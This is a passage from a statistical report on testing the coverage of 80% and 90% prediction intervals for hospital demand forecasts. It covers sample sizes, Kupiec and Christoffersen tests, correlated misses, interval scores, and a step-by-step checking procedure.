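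The good results are just as uncertain. The biased model's 90% bootstrap intervals contained nine of ten outcomes, matching the nominal rate, but their true coverage could still be as low as 55%. The intensive care intervals contained all ten outcomes, but that doesn't establish that they were too wide. Intervals with 80% coverage would contain all ten 11% of the time, and those with 90% coverage would do so 35% of the time.

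### How many forecasts a test needs

A test can fail to reject bad intervals because it has too little data. With ten forecasts, a test that rejects an 80% interval when five or fewer outcomes fall inside it would wrongly reject a good interval about 3% of the time. If the true coverage were 60%, the test's power, or chance of detecting the problem, would be only 37%.

Suppose a tester wants 80% power and accepts a 5% chance of rejecting intervals with nominal coverage. If nominal coverage is p₀ and true coverage is p₁, the number of independent forecasts needed is approximately

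n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

| Shortfall in true coverage | Forecasts needed for 80% intervals | Forecasts needed for 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 12,700 | 7,250 |
| 2 points | 3,200 | 1,860 |
| 5 points | 530 | 315 |
| 10 points | 137 | 85 |
| 20 points | 36 | 24 |

A hospital would need about a year and a half of daily forecasts, or ten years of weekly ones, to tell 75% coverage from 80%. The number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples that number.

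Passing a test also doesn't show that coverage is close to nominal. If 48 of 60 outcomes fall inside 80% intervals, the observed rate matches the target, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true coverage still runs from about 68% to 89%. Ruling out gaps of more than about five percentage points takes about 250 forecasts for 80% intervals and 140 for 90% intervals, even if the observed rate matches the target perfectly.

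Bank regulators have met the same problem. A bank's 1% value-at-risk is a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, so it works like one limit of a prediction interval. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, cites a calculation for a bank whose losses exceed the limit on 3% of days because it understates its risk. A standard test detects the understatement only 65% of the time with one year of daily data, and about 90% of the time with two. Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, warns that tests with such low power can classify inaccurate models as acceptable.

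The Basle Committee, which sets international standards for banks, acknowledged that some test results are inconclusive on their own, so the rules that Campbell describes use graded penalties. A bank with up to four excess losses in 250 days keeps the lowest capital multiplier, 3. The multiplier rises with further excess losses and reaches 4 at ten, when the bank must also fix its model. If losses are independent, an accurate model has five or more excess losses about 11% of the time, and a model with three times the stated rate of excess losses has four or fewer about 13% of the time.

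### Comparing two constructions on the same outcomes

As in the simulations, testing two kinds of interval against the same outcomes removes much of the noise from the comparison. Suppose a planner tries methods A and B on 200 days. Both intervals contain the outcome on 150 days, only A's does on 18, only B's does on six, and neither does on 26. Coverage is 84% for A and 78% for B.

A and B were tested on the same 200 days and agree on 176 of them, so McNemar's test uses only the other 24 to distinguish them. If the methods had equal coverage, each of those 24 days would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, would have a probability of only 2.3%. If the two rates had instead come from separate sets of 200 days, chance would produce a difference of six points or more about 13% of the time.

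This test is not useful when one interval always contains the other. In the hospital study, the bootstrap moves each plug-in limit outwards or leaves it unchanged, so every outcome inside the plug-in interval is also inside the bootstrap interval. Of the 54 pairs of plug-in and bootstrap rates in the hospital and synthetic tables, the bootstrap rate is higher in 33, equal in 21 and lower in none. No set of outcomes could have given the plug-in intervals higher coverage, so these counts don't show that the bootstrap intervals are better.

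For nested intervals, it is better to count the outcomes that fall inside the wider interval but outside the narrower one. At the 95% level, the acute plug-in intervals contained seven of the ten outcomes and the bootstrap intervals contained nine, so two outcomes fell in the added range. The exact 95% confidence interval for this share is 3% to 56%, so the size of the improvement is almost unknown.

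Higher coverage is not always better. If the plug-in interval covers 75% of outcomes and the bootstrap interval covers 85%, both are five points from an 80% target. A planner choosing between them would need to decide whether having more outcomes fall outside the interval is worse than having wider intervals.

### When forecasts share their errors

The binomial calculations assume independent misses. If r₁ is the correlation between misses in consecutive forecasts, r₂ the correlation between misses two forecasts apart, and so on, then n forecasts provide about as much information about coverage as

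n / [1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + …)]

independent ones. This number is the effective sample size.

Overlapping horizons can make the effective sample size much smaller than n, the number of forecasts. Suppose the number of occupied beds changes by an independent random amount each day, and a planner issues a forecast every day for seven days ahead. Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts share six of their seven daily changes, so their errors have a correlation of 6/7. The correlation between their misses is lower, about 0.54 for 80% intervals. Accounting for the correlations between misses for forecasts up to six days apart means dividing n by about 3.6, so 60 forecasts give about as much information about coverage as 17 independent ones. The standard error of the coverage rate rises from 5 percentage points to 10.

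Even when forecasts made h steps ahead are ideal, their hits may be dependent up to h − 1 steps apart, as Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*. Yang and colleagues avoided overlapping forecast periods by forecasting from one Monday to the next, which left them only ten outcomes. Under the assumptions above, 70 daily forecasts over the same ten weeks would have carried about as much information as 20 independent ones, or about twice as much as the ten weekly forecasts.

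Errors that persist through an outbreak reduce the effective sample further, even when the horizons don't overlap. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole blocks of related cases instead of single ones. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), each patient contributed several correlated records, and resampling patients instead of separate sequences of records widened the confidence intervals by median factors of 1.47 to 1.68 on three data sets. Widening an interval by a factor of 1.5 is equivalent to losing more than half the sample. For a coverage rate, the blocks could be months or epidemic waves.

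Forecasts issued on the same day for different horizons share errors too, so five horizons do not provide five times the evidence of one. The planner must also decide whether the intervals need to cover each period separately or the whole path, a distinction Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino (2012) draw in *Empirical Simultaneous Prediction Regions for Path-Forecasts*. If six 95% intervals were independent, all six would contain their outcomes only 73.5% of the time. Positive correlation usually raises that figure, but a manager who needs the whole week to stay within limits needs wider intervals than one who checks a single day.

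The two synthetic examples in the hospital study have a different weakness, because each uses a single set of patient counts. Given the county's expected counts, the simulated patient counts are independent from day to day, so when the forecast is perfect, the 60 test days provide nearly 60 separate outcomes. But these outcomes all depend on one epidemic curve and one set of early data, so the examples cannot show how coverage varies between data sets.

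Sixty outcomes are also far too few to show whether the plug-in and bootstrap intervals differ in coverage. By the earlier calculation, having to estimate the hospital's share lowers the plug-in interval's coverage by about half a percentage point. Detecting a drop that small from an 80% target would take about 50,000 independent forecasts. Repeating the simulation 1,000 times would have provided 60,000, and Yang and colleagues report computing times of only 1.25 to 4.25 seconds for their models.

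*A Bayesian susceptible-infectious-hospitalized-ventilated-recovered model to predict demand for COVID-19 inpatient care* averages its results over 500 simulated data sets, with forecasts for the next 14 days at two stages of an epidemic, a lockdown and a surge. Even if the 14 daily intervals in each data set all contained the observed values or all missed them, the standard error of a 95% coverage rate would be about one percentage point.

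### The Kupiec and Christoffersen tests

Two standard tests of coverage come from work on bank risk. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, tests whether the overall share of misses is right. Let α be the nominal miss rate, x the number of misses in n forecasts, and a = x/n the observed miss rate. The test statistic is

LR = 2 log{[(1 − a)/(1 − α)]ⁿ⁻ˣ × (a/α)ˣ}.

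The likelihood-ratio statistic compares the likelihood of the observed hits and misses under the observed miss rate with their likelihood under the nominal rate. It equals zero when the two rates match and grows as they move apart. If the nominal rate is correct, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so a value above 3.84 rejects the nominal rate at the 5% level.

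For four misses in ten, LR is 2.1 for an 80% interval and 6.2 for a 90% interval, so the test leads to the same conclusions as the exact test. But for the 80% interval, the chi-squared approximation gives a probability of 15%, while doubling the exact tail gives 24%. Wallis (2001) recasts tests of this kind as ordinary chi-squared tests on tables of counts and considers their exact distributions in small samples.

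Kupiec's test ignores the order of the misses. An 80% interval that misses on 20 consecutive days out of 100 gets the same result as one whose 20 misses are scattered. In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) therefore requires a one-step-ahead interval to have both the right miss rate and independent misses. If yesterday's miss makes another more likely today, today's interval should have been wider or centred elsewhere.

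His test counts what follows each hit and each miss. Suppose a planner has 101 days of 80% intervals, which give 100 pairs of consecutive days:

| | Hit today | Miss today | Miss rate today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit yesterday | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Miss yesterday | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The overall miss rate is exactly 20%, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. To test independence, the planner compares the likelihood under the two separate miss rates with the likelihood under the common rate of 20%:

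LR = 2[70 log(0.875/0.8) + 10 log(0.125/0.2) + 10 log(0.5/0.8) + 10 log(0.5/0.2)] = 12.1.

This is far above 3.84, so the misses cluster. The sum of the two statistics tests both properties together, with a threshold of 5.99. The clustering also makes the 80% coverage rate less precise. The correlation between consecutive misses is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, and if it decays geometrically, the 100 days give about as much information as 45 independent days.

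The test compares only consecutive forecasts, so it can overlook other patterns, such as misses a week apart when a hospital underestimates arrivals every Monday. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found the test unsuitable for market data with regular daily cycles in volatility and used regressions instead. A hospital could similarly regress misses on the day of the week. For forecasts several days ahead, the test can also reject good intervals, because overlapping horizons make their misses cluster. A planner with daily seven-day forecasts can split them into seven series, one for each weekday, and test each with a stricter threshold to allow for the seven tests.

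A forecaster can also pass both tests with useless intervals, as Taylor (2021) describes in *Evaluating Quantile-Bounded and Expectile-Bounded Interval Forecasts*. For an 80% interval, the forecaster draws a random number each day. With 80% probability the interval covers every possible number of arrivals, and otherwise it lies entirely above or entirely below them, with 10% probability each. The miss rate is right, and the misses are independent and split evenly between the two sides. Taylor proposes also testing whether the misses are unrelated to the interval's limits, and these intervals would fail that test. He acknowledges that there may be other ways to game the tests.

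### When annual coverage hides a bad winter

*Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* (2024) tested three kinds of 95% interval on data from 23 countries for 2016 to 2018, none of it used for training or calibration. One assumed a negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary more than a Poisson distribution does. The other two, labelled SN and RQ, were empirical.

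| Interval | Whole year | Dec–Feb | Mar–May | Jun–Aug | Sep–Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 93% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| Empirical SN | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Empirical RQ | 86% | 86% | 82% | 86% | 91% |

The negative binomial intervals had the best annual coverage of the three. But they were least reliable in winter, when deaths are hardest to predict, missing 15% of outcomes, three times the nominal rate. In autumn they missed only 1%. The SN intervals had lower annual coverage, but it varied much less between seasons.

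Pooling 23 countries makes these rates look more precise than they are, because neighbouring countries often have flu outbreaks at the same time and three years contain only about three winters. The seasonal gap for the negative binomial intervals is large and plausible, but it might have been smaller in a run of mild winters.

A tester should choose such groups before looking at the results. With 12 independent groups and a 5% test in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% even if coverage is correct in every group. Dividing the 5% by the number of groups keeps the overall chance at or below 5% but makes real problems harder to find. Apart from season and horizon, Allen and colleagues mention grouping forecasts by interval length, which shows whether narrow intervals contain the outcome less often than they should.

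### Combining width and misses in one score

A tester can rank methods by width and misses together using the interval score from the start of the report, where lower is better. The score is the interval's width plus 2/α for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval. This 2/α is 10 for an 80% interval and 20 for a 90% interval.

The factor 2/α makes the correct limits the best choice. If a planner raises the upper limit by one small unit, the extra width adds 1 to the score, but the penalty falls by 2/α on days when the outcome lies above the limit. Raising the limit is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of exceeding it is greater than α/2. For an 80% interval, the two effects balance when 10% of outcomes lie above the upper limit. The same argument applies to the lower limit.

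Intervals that have good coverage for bad reasons can therefore still score badly. In the earlier example of a forecast that was seven arrivals too high, over-wide 80% intervals covered 78.9% of outcomes, but their average score would be 33.7, compared with 24.6 for the correct interval. Taylor's useless intervals would score far worse because they are extremely wide.

In the mortality study, the ranking by score is also the reverse of the ranking by annual coverage. The SN intervals had the better average score, 0.346 against 0.365 for the negative binomial intervals. Most of the difference comes from winter, when the SN intervals scored 0.467 and the negative binomial intervals 0.553. In summer the negative binomial intervals did better, with 0.287 against 0.310.

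The score works as intended only if forecasters know which limits to report. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. The shortest interval with 80% coverage runs from 0 to 1.61 hours, and all the waiting times it misses are above its upper limit. The central interval, from 0.11 to 2.30 hours, misses 10% on each side. The shortest interval has a worse average score, 3.61 against 3.25 for the central one, so the score penalises a forecaster who was right to report the shortest interval.

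Askanazi and colleagues examine what to do when the tester knows only the nominal coverage and not the intended limits. If two sets of intervals are both calibrated, the usual advice is to prefer the shorter ones. If they aren't, the tester has to weigh width against coverage, and several popular methods for this fail basic requirements. For example, a score that trades one for the other at a constant rate can favour arbitrarily short intervals that almost never contain the outcome. They see these failures as a reason to ask for full probability distributions instead. When the tester can set the rules, a simpler solution is to ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles.

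An average score does not reveal whether a method did badly because its intervals were miscalibrated or because the outcomes were hard to predict. Allen and colleagues separate these causes by writing the expected score as

uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score from always issuing the same interval, based on the overall distribution of outcomes. Discrimination is how much the forecaster's intervals would improve on that score if their limits were corrected. Miscalibration is how much worse the score is with the uncorrected limits than with the corrected ones.

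Suppose arrivals are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 in winter, and a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5 in summer. A planner who knows both means uses a half-width of 9.5 all year. The intervals cover about 66% of outcomes in winter and 94% in summer, which averages 80%. If the seasons are equally long, the scores are as follows:

| Intervals | Winter | Summer | Average score |
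|---|---|---|---|
| One interval all year | 35.7–68.4 | 35.7–68.4 | 41.1 |
| The planner's | 50.5–69.5 | 30.5–49.5 | 28.7 |
| Corrected | 47.2–72.8 | 33.6–46.4 | 26.3 |

Uncertainty is 41.1, discrimination is 41.1 − 26.3 = 14.8, and miscalibration is 28.7 − 26.3 = 2.4. The planner's intervals are very informative about the season, and resizing them would improve them slightly. An overall coverage of 80% would not have shown either of these things.

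Here the tester could find the corrected limits by grouping all the days with the same issued interval. Allen and colleagues call the forecast auto-calibrated if, in every such group, 10% of outcomes fall below the interval and 10% above it. In real records, almost every interval is different, so almost every group would contain only one outcome. They therefore estimate the corrected limits by isotonic distributional regression, which assumes that outcomes tend to be higher when an interval's limits are higher. This tests a property somewhat weaker than auto-calibration but much stronger than correct overall coverage. It is equivalent to auto-calibration if the true conditional limits rise with the issued ones.

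The estimates should be interpreted cautiously in small samples. The regression's corrections are fitted and scored on the same outcomes, so even perfect intervals will usually appear slightly miscalibrated.

### A procedure for checking 80% and 90% intervals

The following steps suit a planner who issues both intervals every day.

1. **Set the rules before seeing any outcomes.** Decide whether an outcome on a limit counts as a hit, which seasons and horizons to examine, and how large a shortfall would matter. Use the sample-size table to choose the length of the test. For whole-number outcomes, compare coverage with the interval's probability under the fitted model. If the intervals promise coverage with stated confidence, expect average coverage above nominal.

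2. **Save each forecast when it is issued.** Record the date, the horizon, the point forecast, all four limits and the version of the model, then add the outcome later. If a plug-in and a bootstrap interval are both under test, save both for every day.

3. **Count outcomes in five zones.** The limits of the two intervals divide the possible outcomes into five ranges, provided the 80% interval lies inside the 90% one. Here is an invented record of 200 one-day-ahead forecasts:

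| Zone | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 90% interval | 10 | 8 |
| Between the two lower limits | 10 | 10 |
| Inside the 80% interval | 160 | 150 |
| Between the two upper limits | 10 | 12 |
| Above the 90% interval | 10 | 20 |

Coverage is 75% for the 80% intervals and 86% for the 90% intervals. Separate exact tests do not reject nominal coverage for either at the 5% level. A chi-squared test of all five zones together does reject it. The squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, add up to 11.4, above the 5% threshold of 9.5 for five zones. The table also shows that the problem lies above the 90% interval, where there were twice as many outcomes as expected. However, good results at two levels do not establish correct coverage at other levels. *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*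 (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) addresses this limitation by testing the whole forecast distribution.

4. **Report counts as well as percentages.** Give the number of hits and forecasts, an exact interval for the true coverage, and the misses on each side. Add the average of forecast minus outcome, the average width and the average interval score. Keep different horizons in separate rows.

5. **Check the order and timing of the misses.** For one-day-ahead forecasts, use Christoffersen's test, then compare miss rates by weekday and by the seasons chosen in advance. If misses cluster, widen the exact interval by resampling blocks of days or by using the effective sample size.

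6. **Compare methods day by day.** If neither interval contains the other, use the days on which only one method has a hit. For nested intervals, count the outcomes in the added strips and report the extra width. In both cases, average the daily difference in interval score, and allow for clustering when calculating its standard error.

7. **Start a new count after any change.** If the planner widens or recentres the intervals because of these results, the old outcomes have become training data, and only later ones can test the new limits.
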